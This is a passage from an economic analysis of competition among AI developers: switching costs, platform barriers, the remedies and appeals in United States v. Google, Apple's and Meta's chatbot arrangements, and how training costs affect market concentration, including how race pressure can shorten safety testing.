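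A company's integrations could tie only that company to an AI supplier, or they could also draw other customers to it. Chan and colleagues expect switching costs to be more durable in business settings, where customers build AI into their workflows and invest in data pipelines, compliance systems and staff training around one supplier. They think this could lock customers in far more than browser defaults did. A bank's work on its own systems helps only the bank, but if the maker of a payroll program connects it to one assistant, every customer of that program gains a reason to choose the same assistant.

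Prompts are a clearer case of a switching cost. A business may spend weeks finding the wording that makes a model sort insurance claims correctly, and more time building tests to check the results. Another model may react differently to the same wording. *The Prompt-Model Coupling Trap* (2026), a post on the engineering blog TianPan.co, reports research in which prompts tuned for one model and reused on another did 27% to 39% worse than prompts tuned for the second. The figure is second-hand and applies to prompts reused without retuning. A company that retunes its prompts would avoid most of the loss.

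Retuning is a nuisance, though, and some teams stay with an older model to avoid it. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Migrate your prompts to new models and optimize them on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), which republishes a post by Amazon's cloud business, calls this "model lock-in" and presents a tool to replace days of manual work. Amazon sells the tool, so it has an interest in making the problem sound serious. Some evidence also suggests that prompts transfer better than the post implies. Cheng, Li and colleagues found in *S2LPP* that models of different sizes tend to prefer the same prompts for answering questions and for a related reasoning task. But a prompt for a single question is much simpler than the instructions for an agent that runs for hours, so the finding may not extend to agents.

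Stored memory makes it harder for individuals to switch assistants. An assistant that has stored a user's allergies, her children's names and how she likes her letters written is hard to replace with one that has none of this information. The difficulty depends on how the memory is stored. If it is a page of ordinary text, she can copy it into another assistant in a minute. Some research systems instead store a user's preferences as a "soft prompt", a set of learned numbers that works with only one model. *Don't Start Over* presents a way to convert soft prompts for a new model, which matched or beat full retraining with up to 98% less computation. That would help a company move its own users to its next model, but a user who wanted to take her memory to a competitor would need the cooperation of the company that holds it.

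Memory attracts new users only indirectly. Chan and colleagues point out that data from locked-in customers might let a supplier improve its product in ways rivals couldn't match. This would turn a switching cost into a network effect, because each user's data would make the product better for everybody. It could happen only if the data were valuable and rivals had no equivalent.

The clearest applications barrier in AI today may be in the chips that models run on. Nvidia supplies most of the specialised processors for AI, and developers have built many tools and libraries around CUDA, its software for using them. A rival chip has to be good enough to justify changing those tools and libraries, and OS/2 was in much the same position.

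The difference between switching costs and an applications barrier matters for safety trade-offs. Suppose a developer spends two extra months testing a model while a rival launches. If the market has only switching costs, the developer loses the customers who commit to the rival during those months, but can compete on equal terms for everyone who comes later. If there is an applications barrier, the makers of apps and tools may choose the rival's platform during the delay, and later customers will follow them. A developer that expects this has much more reason to cut the test short.

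### What weakens the barrier

Part of the old barrier came from the number and complexity of the Windows APIs, which IBM couldn't copy even with a massive investment. Models take instructions in plain language, so a person who can ask one chatbot for a summary can ask any other. The interface for software is also much simpler, since in the basic case a program sends text and gets text back. According to TianPan.co (2026), every major provider now offers an interface compatible with OpenAI's. The remaining difficulty is that models respond differently to the same request.

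Microsoft also had an advantage that AI developers mostly lack. Old programs kept running on each new version of Windows, which made it easier to stay with Microsoft than to leave. AI developers retire old models, and the replacements may respond differently to the same prompts. A customer who has to retest everything anyway can test a competitor's model at the same time with little extra work. AI developers might gain Microsoft's advantage if they learned to keep behaviour stable from one model to the next.

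Connection standards do for AI tools roughly what Sun hoped Java would do for programs. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common format for connecting models to outside tools and data. If the train company builds its booking tool to this standard, the tool can in principle work with every assistant that supports it. Chan and colleagues report that Anthropic introduced MCP and Skills, which package instructions for particular tasks, and that OpenAI and Google adopted both within months. Microsoft had good reason to resist Java because Windows was already dominant. No AI company has been in that position, and a firm that is unsure of winning has more to gain from a shared standard.

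Even with a common format, each assistant's owner still decides which tools to approve, how prominently to show them and what to charge. The train company's tool might work on every assistant, but customers might see it on only one.

AI may also reduce the cost of porting itself. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes moving Bun, a program that runs and packages JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust, mostly with an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Parallel agents translated 535,496 lines of Zig in about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, and two AI reviews checked each change. At first nothing compiled, and the agents needed about 12 more hours to fix some 1,600 errors. The whole job took 11 days.

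*The Rustification of Bun*, an account reposted on a discussion forum, puts the cost at about $165,000 at the standard price for using the model. It also quotes Sumner's estimate that a small team would have needed a full year. If that means four engineers at $200,000 each, AI cut the cost by about four-fifths. The same reduction in the earlier example would cut the cost of porting from £200,000 to about £40,000, and the smallest system worth porting to would need 200,000 users instead of a million. BeOS, with 750,000 users, would have been well above that threshold.

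Several things make it hard to generalise from Bun. Anthropic has owned it since December 2025 and employs Sumner, so the account comes from the company whose model did the work. Sumner also wrote the original program and spent most of the 11 days watching the agents and correcting their instructions, and the $165,000 doesn't include his time. Most importantly, few programs can be checked as thoroughly as Bun. The programmer Willison (2026) quotes Sumner as saying that its test suite had a million separate checks that didn't depend on the programming language.

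The new version seems to work. Sumner wrote that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had used it since a 17 June release, and that "barely anyone noticed" apart from a slightly faster start on Linux. Willison examined his copy and found signs of a Bun version newer than any official release, which fits Sumner's account.

Moving a program between languages is also easier in one respect than moving it between platforms. Bun's developers controlled both the original code and the new version. A company that moves its tools from one assistant to another has to work with different rules on payment, permissions and access to the user's data, and AI can't remove those rules by translating code. Cheaper porting wouldn't have helped Netscape much either, because Microsoft's exclusive contracts kept Netscape's browser away from users.

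Copying a whole platform might become easier too. IBM failed partly because Microsoft added new APIs faster than IBM could copy the old ones. A few dozen AI agents might keep up, but they would need a way to check that their copy behaved like the original, such as the tests Bun had, and the original's owner would have no reason to provide one.

### Platform or middleware

An AI assistant on Windows or Android is in much the same position as Navigator was on Windows. People add it to the system they already have, other companies can build tools for it, and it works on many kinds of device. Someone who books trains and edits spreadsheets through an assistant has less reason to care which operating system she uses. Assistants could therefore weaken the older applications barriers, including what remains of the one around Windows.

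The owners of those older platforms have responded by adding AI to them. Google has put its Gemini models into Android, Chrome and Search, and Microsoft has put Copilot into Windows and Office. Chan and colleagues doubt that such defaults can lock people in, because anybody can open a competing assistant in a browser. The next section covers how much default placement matters.

For a company that makes tools, the assistant is itself the platform. A further layer may form on top of it. Amazon's service, for example, lets a business test its prompts on several models and move between them, so the business depends less on any single model developer and more on Amazon. Middleware tends to move the barrier in this way. If Navigator had succeeded, Netscape might have gained the barrier that Microsoft feared losing, although the browser claim failed because nobody had shown that this would happen.

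How model developers compete depends on which layer collects the tools and the memory. Developers are competing for a platform that might tip if both stay inside each developer's own assistant. If they collect instead in independent software that can call any model, models are closer to interchangeable parts, and developers have to win each customer again with every release.

### Signs that a barrier is forming

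The share of new tools that work with only one assistant, together with the reasons their makers give, is a better indicator of an applications barrier than the total number of tools. Even a hundred thousand tools create no barrier if they all work with other assistants too. In the 1990s developers wrote for Windows first, and those who ported a program often charged more for the second version. If toolmakers begin to say that the smaller assistants have too few users to be worth supporting, the first half of the loop is in place.

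New customers' choices are the best evidence of whether an AI platform has a network effect. These customers have no stored memory or tuned prompts, so switching costs can't explain what they choose. If they pick the leading assistant for its tools even though a competitor has a better or cheaper model, they are responding to a network effect. If they mostly pick the better model while existing customers stay with the leader, the market has switching costs but little network effect.

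The habit of using several assistants is also worth watching, though it is weaker than some accounts suggest. Chan and colleagues think it makes a winner-take-all outcome less likely, and they cite a February 2026 report that one in five AI users had more than one app. Many of the other four in five could presumably switch in an afternoon, but measured switching between models is better evidence of whether people do. A fall in the share of people with several assistants would still make tipping more likely, for the reasons given in the last section.

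Pricing can reveal an existing barrier. Microsoft set the price of Windows 98 without considering the prices of other operating systems. Its own study found that it could have charged $49 for an upgrade, but it chose $89, which the study found would bring in the most revenue. If an AI company could likewise ignore its competitors' prices, and keep its customers while others released several rounds of better models, something besides quality would be protecting it.

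Changes to shared standards may give an earlier warning. Microsoft offered developers a version of Java with attractive additions that worked only on Windows, instead of rejecting Java openly. The equivalent today would be an assistant that supports MCP but reserves its most useful features for tools written in its own format, or one that accepts memory from competitors but won't export its own. A company might have good technical reasons for either choice, but either would be more worrying if the company already had most of the users and toolmakers then stopped supporting its competitors.

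## Default placement: United States v. Google and AI assistants

Google has handled roughly 80% or more of American searches since 2009, even though trying a different search engine takes a few seconds and nobody has to write programs for one before it becomes useful. In October 2020 the US Department of Justice and a group of states sued Google, arguing that it protected its position by paying for default placement, the preset choice on a device, browser or app. After a nine-week trial in 2023, Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had unlawfully maintained two monopolies, one in general search and one in the text advertisements that appear with the results (US District Court for the District of Columbia, *Memorandum Opinion*, 2024).

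AI assistants reach people through the same phones and browsers as search engines, so United States v. Google is good evidence of what a default is worth and how to tell whether companies are really competing for one.

### How a default pays for itself

Being the default search engine brings Google searches. Google records what people type, which results they click and how soon they come back to try another. It uses these records to improve how it finds and ranks pages. It also learns which advertisements people click, so it can show more relevant ones and earn more from each search. It pays part of that income to Apple, Samsung and others to remain the default, which brings in more searches.

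In 2021 Google paid $26.3 billion for default placement, almost four times all its other search costs combined. It paid Apple alone about $20 billion in 2022. The 2020 payment to Apple was roughly half that and equalled 17.5% of Apple's operating profit.

The contracts covered about half of all searches in the United States.

| Where people search | Share of US searches |
|---|---|
| Apple devices, through defaults under Google's contract with Apple | 28% |
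| Android devices, through defaults under contracts with phone makers and carriers | 19.4% |
| Firefox and other independent browsers, through defaults under contract | 2.3% |
| Google's Chrome browser, where users downloaded it themselves | 20% |
| Everywhere else | 30% |

Many of the searches in the last row also go to Google, for example when somebody types google.com into a browser.

As a result, Google receives nine times as many searches a day as all its rivals together, and nineteen times as many on phones. One of its main ranking systems uses 13 months of data, and Bing, Microsoft's search engine, would need more than 17 years to collect as much. The difference matters most for unusual searches. Michael Whinston, an economist who testified for the government, compared 3.7 million distinct search phrases on the two engines and found that 93% appeared only on Google and 4.8% only on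 Bing. If someone looks up a part number for a 30-year-old dishwasher, Google is much more likely to have data on which page helped the last person who searched for it.

Google replied that rivals could manage with less data if they innovated as much as it had. This is partly right, since each extra search improves an engine less than the one before, and Google's newer ranking systems are trained on about a billion examples, while older ones used up to a trillion. But Mehta noted that Google still pays to store and process enormous amounts of data, and that a small engine gains the most from each addition. Bing's record supports him. Its results are now nearly as good as Google's on desktop computers, where Microsoft's Edge browser sends it searches by default, but it is further behind on phones, where it has no such supply. Microsoft was also slow to build a good search product for phones,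 which may explain part of the gap.

### How many people keep the default

In a 2015 study, Google secretly changed the search engine on 26 people's iPhones from Google to Bing, and twelve of them didn't notice. In a larger study in 2020, more than half of American iPhone users were unsure which search engine their browser used. Those who want to switch may find it awkward, since replacing Google's search box with Bing's on an Android phone took ten steps.

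The opposite seems to be true on Windows computers, where Google has 80% of searches even though Bing is the default. Most of them go through Chrome, which users have to download, but the browser can't be the whole explanation, because Google already had about 80% when it launched Chrome. Many users also went back to Google when the Firefox browser switched its default from Google to Yahoo in 2014. Mehta reasoned, based on testimony by the behavioural economist Antonio Rangel, that defaults are weaker when the product is poor or people already prefer a well-known rival. He noted that people who stay on Edge use Bing for 80% of their searches. That figure probably exaggerates the effect of the default, because many people who dislike Bing will already have left Edge for Chrome.

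Google's private forecasts are better evidence, because Google had money at stake in getting them right. In 2016 it estimated that if it lost the default on Apple devices, it would recover only 30% of the affected searches on iPhones and 70% on Macs. In 2020 it expected that losing the default would reduce its iPhone searches by 60% to 80% and lead to a net revenue loss of $28.2 billion to $32.7 billion.

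If the 2016 figure for iPhones applied to all searches under the Apple contract, 70% of them would stay with the new default. The contract covers 28% of American searches, so about a fifth of the whole market would move, or somewhat less because Mac users switch back more readily. Bing has about 6% of the market, so winning this contract could roughly quadruple its share.

### "Competition for the contract"

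Google argued that it had won the defaults fairly. It said that Apple and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, wanted to offer a default search engine, compared the candidates and chose the best. Courts had accepted in earlier cases that companies can compete for an exclusive contract, which gives the buyer the benefits of both rivalry and exclusivity. On this view, a distributor that sends all its searches to Google is like a city that gives its water franchise to the best bidder.

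Mehta accepted that Google had long been the best search engine, had kept innovating and had seen the importance of phones before Microsoft did. He still called the competition "illusory", because "Google has no true competitor".

The search market had changed little. Google's share rose from about 80% in 2009 to nearly 90% in 2020, while Bing never had more than 11%. In 22 years, only Yahoo had taken a default from Google, on Firefox, and Mozilla returned to Google three years later. Only two notable search engines, DuckDuckGo and Neeva, had entered the market in 15 years. DuckDuckGo had 2.1% of searches after more than a decade. Neeva, whose founder Sridhar Ramaswamy used to run Google's advertising business, raised enough money and built its own index of the web, but closed its search engine after failing to become the default on any major browser.

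Eddy Cue, a senior Apple executive, testified that Microsoft could offer "no price" that would persuade Apple to preload Bing. Mozilla called switching from Google a "losing proposition" because no rival could earn as much from each search.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a phone maker's default brings in 10 billion searches a year. Google earns 10p from each and pays the phone maker 40% of that, or £400 million. A rival earns only 6p from each search, and a third of the phone's users go back to Google anyway. Its whole income from the deal would be £400 million, so it would have to give the phone maker everything just to match Google's offer. Google could go much higher. If it lost the default, it would still earn £333 million from the users who came back, so keeping the default is worth paying up to £667 million. (The example ignores the cost of running a search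 engine, which makes the rival's position worse.)

The payments also discouraged Apple from becoming a competitor. Apple had hired Google's former head of search and built some parts of a search engine. In 2018 it estimated that leaving Google would cost it more than $12 billion in revenue over five years, even if it kept 80% of the searches. It estimated separately that running a full search engine would cost another $6 billion a year.

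Apple had also asked for looser terms. Its first contract with Google, in 2002, involved no shared revenue and let Apple offer other search engines. Around 2005, Google worried that Yahoo might replace it and proposed sharing revenue in return for exclusive default placement. Apple tried in 2009 and again in 2012 to keep the payments without promising the default, and Google refused both times. In 2016, Google obtained a clause requiring the default in Apple's Safari browser to stay "substantially similar", because it was worried that Apple was increasingly suggesting websites directly, which let users skip the search page.

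In the auction that Demsetz described, bidders offered a low price to the households that would use the water, whereas Google and its rivals offer money to the company that controls the phone. If a city gave its water franchise to whoever paid the city most, households would still pay a monopoly price and the city would receive much of the profit. In search, Apple receives a large share of the profit, and the money comes from advertisers. Mehta found that Google had charged them more than a competitive market would allow.

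### How to tell whether the contest is real

Mehta's reasoning suggests four conditions for a real contest, though he set no formal test. At least one other company must be able to win at a price it can afford, and the buyer must be able to switch to it without an unacceptable loss. The contract must also come up for bids often enough, and the buyer must seriously consider the alternatives. Google's contract with Apple ran for five years from 2021, neither side could end it early, and options could extend it to 2031. The Mozilla and Android contracts lasted two or three years, but Mehta saw no meaningful rebidding for them either.

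The remaining requirement is that a company that loses one round must still have what it needs to compete in the next. The London bus contracts in the first section meet this requirement fairly well, because a company that loses a route keeps its buses and can bid again. But a search engine that loses a default placement also loses the searches it needs to improve, so its next bid will be weaker.

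Stable market shares are weaker evidence than this, because a company that really is better every year would also win every year. Even "no price" is ambiguous, because Apple might also refuse a bad search engine at any price in a fair contest. The interpretation depends on why Bing was worse. Google deserved to keep winning if Microsoft just built a poorer product, but if Bing was worse largely because Google's contracts kept searches away from it, Google's earlier wins helped to cause the later ones.

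The law didn't require Mehta to separate these causes exactly. Following the Microsoft ruling, he asked whether the contracts were reasonably capable of contributing significantly to Google's monopoly, and concluded that they were. Google objected that it had used much the same contracts before it was dominant. Mehta answered that a monopolist may break the law with an exclusive contract that might be harmless from a small company, because only the monopolist can use it to shut rivals out of most of the market.

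### The remedies

In September 2025 Mehta decided what Google would have to change, and in December he entered the final judgment. Google can still pay to be the default, but the judgment limits default contracts to one year and bans exclusive deals for distributing Google's search engine, Chrome browser and Gemini app.

The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), which accompanied the judgment, also describes duties to help rivals. Google must give qualified competitors information about its search index and certain data about its users' searches. It must also supply them with search results and text advertisements (syndication). A technical committee helps the government enforce these duties. The remedies last six years, according to PPC Land's *google asks appeals court to throw out its entire search monopoly loss*.

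Mehta refused to make Google sell Chrome or to require screens that ask each user to choose a search engine. He also refused to ban the payments completely, because he expected a ban to harm third parties.

Yearly contracts bring search closer to franchise bidding. A rival that improves its product in the second year of a five-year contract has to wait three more years to bid, but under the new rule it can bid within twelve months. In older cases, courts also presumed that exclusive contracts of a year or less were lawful, on the reasoning that a competitor could wait for them to end.

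But rebidding alone wouldn't help the rival in the example above, because it would lose by the same margin every year. The rival also has to earn more from each search and keep more of its users, and Google's duties to share data and syndicate results are meant to help with both. If they raised the rival's income to 9p a search and only a tenth of users went back to Google, the rival could bid up to £810 million. Google could still outbid that, but it would have to pay about twice the original £400 million, and a slightly better rival would win.

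The one-year limit on default contracts makes a default easier to challenge but less valuable to win. A new search engine might accept a loss in its first year to collect data and build habits among users. With only one year guaranteed, it may lose the default before it recovers that loss.

The practical effect is still hard to judge. Koenig (2026) reports in *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays* that in late October 2026, almost a year after the judgment, Mehta was worried about how long preparations for data sharing and syndication were taking.

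### Why the remedies cover AI

Chatbots were a small part of the case at trial, but by the time Mehta considered remedies, he saw them as a serious threat to ordinary search engines. He therefore wanted to stop Google from extending its dominance in search to AI, for example by paying phone makers to preload its Gemini app exclusively.

The government wanted the remedies to cover any product that used generative AI, which would have included features of Google Photos and Gmail. Google proposed a short list of specific product types. Mehta chose to cover products whose main functions include using public information to answer questions on a wide range of topics. This definition covers Gemini but not a tool that only touches up photographs.

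AI companies can also benefit from the remedies. Mehta named OpenAI, alongside Microsoft and DuckDuckGo, as a company that would have no trouble renewing its status as a qualified competitor each year. It is less certain how much AI companies will be able to do with Google's search results. *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results*, a November 2026 report by Koenig, says the technical committee thinks the results can go to AI companies while "grounding", or basing a model's answer on material it has retrieved, is blocked. An assistant under that restriction could presumably show Google's links but not write its answers from them, which would remove much of the benefit.

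The Washington Legal Foundation supports Google's appeal. One of its main criticisms of the judgment, in *United States v. Google LLC* (2026), is that no court has decided whether Google broke the law in any market for generative AI. The objection has some force, since the trial was about search. But tipping may be hard to reverse, as the second section explained, so a court that waits for proof of a monopoly in AI assistants could act too late for a modest restriction to be enough.

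### The appeals

Google appealed in January 2026 and wants the appeals court to overturn the whole ruling. It says in its opening brief, quoted in MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*, that it "prevailed in the marketplace fair and square". It argues that Apple and Mozilla "sensibly chose" it because it gave their users the best experience and earned them the most money. Google also said in a public statement, reported in AFP's *Google files to appeal decision in search monopoly case* (2026), that Mehta had overlooked rapid innovation and intense competition, including from well-funded start-ups.

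The Justice Department and the states defend the ruling but think the remedies are too weak. They gave notice of their own appeal in February 2026, and their main complaint is that Google is still allowed to pay for defaults. In the US Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026), they argue that Mehta gave other considerations priority when he should first have decided whether a payment ban was necessary to restore competition. Dreid (2026), in *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*, quotes the states' warning that Google would remain "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct".

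The government's argument fits the loop well. Google spends advertising income on default placement, which brings it more searches, and a ban on the payments would cut that connection. Data sharing leaves the connection in place but is meant to give rivals some of the benefit.

A ban would have drawbacks, though. Motorola, which makes Android phones, told the court that Google's payments were vital (Koenig, 2026, *Motorola Tells DC Circ. That Google Search Payments 'Vital'*). A ban might also help Google at first, because Google would save more than $26 billion a year and keep every user who prefers its search engine anyway. With no payments to lose, distributors would have a stronger reason to try another search engine, but only if they thought its results were good enough.

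The two sides jointly asked the D.C. Circuit to hear the case as early as 9 December 2026. The court instead scheduled argument for January, Perlman (2026) reported on 23 November in *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*. As of that date, both the ruling and the remedies could still change on appeal.

### Whether the loop works for assistants

An AI assistant on a phone can benefit from habit as much as a search engine can. Rangel testified that habits form quickly when people repeat a task often on a familiar device and get an instant response. Asking a chatbot a question fits that description. Having to find and download an app also deters many people. Google receives only about 10% of its searches on Apple devices through its own search app.

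The data part of the loop is weaker. Google didn't use search data to build its language models LaMDA and PaLM, and Neeva used AI to make a search engine that needed less of that data. But when an assistant looks something up, it still has to select which pages to rely on, and Ramaswamy told the District Court that click data remained very helpful for that. Search data therefore helps an assistant little in writing a birthday poem, but quite a lot in finding a local pharmacy that is open tonight.

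Conversations could give developers another kind of feedback, such as which questions people repeat and which answers they reject. This would matter for competition only if the largest assistant learned much more than one with, say, a tenth of the users. Search is an imperfect guide to whether it would, because a search engine gets a clear signal from each click, while a user may accept a chatbot's wrong answer without complaint.

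The first popular chatbots also reached their users without default placement. People visited the ChatGPT website or downloaded the app because they had heard of it. Experience on Windows suggests that such users will often return to the product they know, so default placement may help a familiar assistant more than a new one.

### Apple's deals with OpenAI and Google

Under its search contract with Google, Apple had more freedom with its voice assistant, Siri, than with Safari. Apple could decide on any basis which questions to Siri counted as searches and had to go to Google, so it could send some questions to an AI company instead.

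In June 2024 Apple announced that Siri would be able to pass questions to OpenAI's ChatGPT. Siri would ask for permission first, and people could use the feature without an OpenAI account. Apple also said it intended to support other models later. This placement gives OpenAI a prominent but limited route to iPhone users, because Siri determines when to offer ChatGPT, users can decline, and anyone can open a rival's app instead.

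Apple's arrangement with Google is different because Google is a supplier inside an Apple product. In January 2026 the two companies announced a multi-year collaboration in which Google's Gemini technology would provide the basis for Apple's own models, including those behind a new version of Siri. A person who likes the new Siri gets used to using Siri, and Apple could later change the underlying model with little effect on that habit. Such a contract can be worth a great deal to the winner, but it gives the lasting advantage mainly to Apple.

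Elon Musk's companies X and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued Apple and OpenAI in a Texas federal court in August 2025. They argued that making ChatGPT the only chatbot built into the iPhone gave OpenAI a supply of user questions that rivals couldn't match. They also accused Apple of favouring ChatGPT in its App Store. Apple and OpenAI denied the claims and asked the court to dismiss the case. But that autumn the judge allowed it to continue, without deciding who was right.

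The claim about questions is the Google loop applied to chatbots, and it would need similar evidence. Mehta knew that the contracts covered half of all searches, and he had Google's own estimates of how many it would lose without them. The equivalent evidence for assistants would be how many questions pass through Siri and how much they improve the model. Suppose 5% of all chatbot questions came through Siri and half of the people asking them would otherwise have used a rival. The deal would then move 2.5% of the market, compared with about 20% for Google's search contract with Apple. At that level, even exclusive placement would have little effect on competition unless the extra questions also made the model noticeably better.

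### Chatbots on WhatsApp

Some disputes are about access rather than defaults. In October 2025 Meta changed the rules of WhatsApp's business service to exclude, starting in January 2026, companies whose main product is a general-purpose chatbot. Meta's own assistant stayed in the app. In December 2025 the European Commission opened an antitrust investigation, and Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the new rules while it completed its own investigation.

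Exclusion is harsher than losing a default because users can't reverse it in their settings. Someone who wants to ask ChatGPT a question while using WhatsApp has to open another app. A large developer loses one channel this way, but a start-up whose chatbot works only inside WhatsApp could lose its whole business.

Whether the rules could decide the market for assistants depends on what people want from one. People who mainly want help with essays or computer code can easily go elsewhere. But if they want an assistant that can join a family chat, find a date that suits everyone and book a restaurant, WhatsApp has an advantage rivals can't copy, because the family already uses it. WhatsApp's network effect could then carry over to Meta's assistant, just as Mehta feared Google's dominance in search might carry over to Gemini.

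### Deadlines and testing

A phone maker chooses its default on a particular date, which can put a developer under pressure to finish by then. Suppose a developer needs two more months to test its new model, but a phone maker will decide next week. The contract would bring in £200 million of profit a year. Waiting costs the developer £1 billion if the contract lasts five years, but only £200 million if it lasts one year, because the developer can bid again twelve months later with a tested model.

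Yearly contracts don't remove the pressure, because they replace one deadline with five. They help if developers will cut a test short to win £1 billion but not to win £200 million. They help less if losing the default for one year also deprives the developer of data and makes it less likely to win the next year's contract, because the developer then loses more than one year's profit by waiting.

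The phone maker could reduce the pressure further by asking for test results before it accepts bids. Apple would take some of the blame if an assistant in its phones gave dangerous advice, and it has far more bargaining power than an individual user. A developer that skipped the two months of tests would then risk losing the contract.

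## Training costs, imitation and the durability of a technical lead

A market can end up with one supplier even if customers have no reason to choose the same one as each other. The water company in the first section served its whole city because a second set of pipes would have been wasteful, and a second training run may be wasteful too. An AI developer pays to train a model once and can then serve each extra customer for very little. If one developer can supply everybody more cheaply than several can, low switching costs won't keep the others in business. But a model is much easier to copy than a network of pipes, so a developer that gets ahead may not keep its lead.

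### One training run or several

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, argue that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly. They separate three kinds of cost. Pre-training produces the general model, and its cost doesn't depend on how many people use the model. Fine-tuning adapts the model to a particular job for much less. After that, each answer costs little to produce. They cite an estimate that training GPT-4, the leading model at the time, cost over $100 million. Since one model can do many kinds of work, its developer can spread the cost of training across many uses.

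Suppose a model costs $2 billion to train and $1 per million tokens to run (tokens are the word fragments developers use to measure text). Over the model's life, customers want 2 billion units of a million tokens each. If one firm serves them all, training adds $1 to the cost of each unit, so the average cost is $2. If two firms each train such a model and split the customers evenly, each has to recover its $2 billion from half as many units, and the average cost is $3.

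| Number of firms | Average cost if customers want 2 billion units | Average cost if customers want 20 billion units |
|---|---|---|
| One | $2.00 | $1.10 |
| Two | $3.00 | $1.20 |
| Four | $5.00 | $1.40 |

One firm is cheapest at either level of demand, so this is a natural monopoly. A second firm adds 50% to the average cost in the smaller market but only 9% in the larger one. Vipra and Korinek point out that a single producer would avoid duplicating the training cost but would have a lot of power over its customers. In the larger market, customers would be better off with two firms charging $1.20 than with a monopolist charging $1.50.

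It is less clear that two firms could both survive. Once they have trained equally good models, either can take the other's customers by charging slightly less, which is profitable at any price above $1. If both keep undercutting each other, the price falls to about $1 and neither recovers its $2 billion. A firm that expects this won't train the second model. Economists call this kind of price war Bertrand competition. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, a revised version of the earlier paper, Korinek and Vipra (2024) thought the market was close to it because observers reported that the leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of running their models.

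Firms can escape a price war if their models differ. A law firm may like the way one model drafts contracts, while a games studio prefers the code another model writes, and neither will switch to save a few cents. Investors may also accept years of losses if they expect large profits later.

The revised paper describes a very different market from the original. In September 2023 OpenAI had a clear technical lead and most of the customers. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that scored above the original GPT-4 on a popular ranking. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and within 17 months its model was in the top three. Korinek and Vipra took this as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could enter. High training costs had not kept rivals out, though many entrants were spending investors' money and had yet to show that they could earn it back.

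### Why a bigger market may not make room for more firms

Training costs will matter less as demand grows, as the table suggests, but only if training still costs $2 billion. The economist John Sutton examined this problem in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991). Technology sets some fixed costs, such as the price of a salt refinery. Firms choose others, such as advertising and research, to win customers from each other, and Sutton called these endogenous sunk costs. He compared food and drink industries in six countries. In industries with little advertising, such as salt and sugar, a larger market could support more firms. In heavily advertised industries, firms in a larger market tended to spend more on advertising, and a few could still hold most of the sales.

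AI developers choose their training budgets in much the same way. Suppose a firm earns $1 per unit after the cost of running its model, and could win another tenth of the market by spending an extra $1 billion on training. In the smaller market, a tenth of the customers is worth $200 million, so the firm wouldn't spend the money. In the larger market, a tenth is worth $2 billion, so it would. Its rival can make the same calculation. If both keep raising their budgets until training costs $20 billion each, the average cost is $3 again despite the tenfold growth in demand, because the extra revenue has paid for better models instead of more developers.

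How far the budgets rise depends on how much the extra money improves the model and how many customers will pay for the improvement. Someone who wants her emails sorted into folders may be happy with last year's model at a tenth of the price. Vipra and Korinek therefore expected a few firms to share the market for the best models, with much stronger competition among less advanced models, where chips and skilled staff are easier to find.

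Training budgets have in fact risen very quickly. Korinek and Vipra cite estimates that developers' spending on computing for frontier models roughly tripled every year over about 15 years. The computing for Google's Gemini Ultra cost about $130 million in 2023. Three more years at that rate would give about $3.8 billion for a model trained in 2026. (This is an extrapolation, and it covers only computing.)

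Developers and cloud companies have to buy the chips for all this in advance. The total stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, more than tripling each year, according to 2026 figures from the research organisation Epoch AI cited in World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. Spending has probably grown more slowly than capacity, because each generation of chips does more work for the money. Many of the chips run existing models instead of training new ones.

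If the cost of training triples every year, revenue from AI has to triple as well to support the same number of frontier developers. Korinek and Vipra weren't sure whether costs or revenue would grow faster. They suspected that rising costs had helped persuade three smaller developers, Inflection AI, Adept and Character.ai, to accept what were in effect takeovers by larger companies in 2024.

However, no cost can triple every year for long. In one projection from the 2023 paper, the computing for a single model would cost more than the annual output of the United States by 2036. If budgets level off while demand keeps growing, the larger market in the table becomes the better guide.

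### Secrets and scarce complements

A developer can recover a large training budget only if rivals can't soon offer an equally good model for less. In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj base their analysis on David Teece's 1986 paper about who profits from an invention. Teece argued that this depends on whether the inventor can stop others from using the knowledge, and on who controls the complementary assets, meaning the other things needed to turn that knowledge into a product.

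Patents give AI developers little protection. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most language models, in 2017, and many ideas in machine learning may be too abstract to patent. Secrecy works better, because developers can hide a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), its training data and the details of how they trained it. Engineers also learn much of the skill by trial and error, such as how to choose the settings for a training run. Azoulay and colleagues compare this to the early years of genetic engineering, when the science was public but spread slowly because newcomers had to learn the techniques from the few people who had already used them.

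Even so, Azoulay and colleagues doubt that secrecy will keep capable rivals out for long. They think complementary assets matter more, especially computing power, systems that can serve millions of users, training data and expertise in safety. Meta, for example, planned to have 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2024, worth about $10 billion at retail prices. A rival that learned every detail of Meta's methods would still need chips to train and run its own model. Advantages of this kind can last for decades. The patents on the formulation of synthetic insulin expired more than two decades ago, yet Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk still dominate the market.

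On this basis, Azoulay and colleagues predicted that a few large companies would control foundation models and that start-ups would mostly build applications on top of them. This seems plausible, but it suggests several rich survivors rather than a single winner. Nvidia supplies the scarcest complement, chips, and has good reason to want many customers. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that it made 98% of the graphics processors in data centres in early 2024. In 2023 Nvidia was giving newer cloud companies such as CoreWeave preferential access to its chips, which Vipra and Korinek saw as a way to keep the cloud market competitive. Computing power would produce one dominant developer only if that developer had far more of it than anyone else, perhaps because it had reserved the supply years ahead or could borrow more cheaply.

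### How rivals catch up

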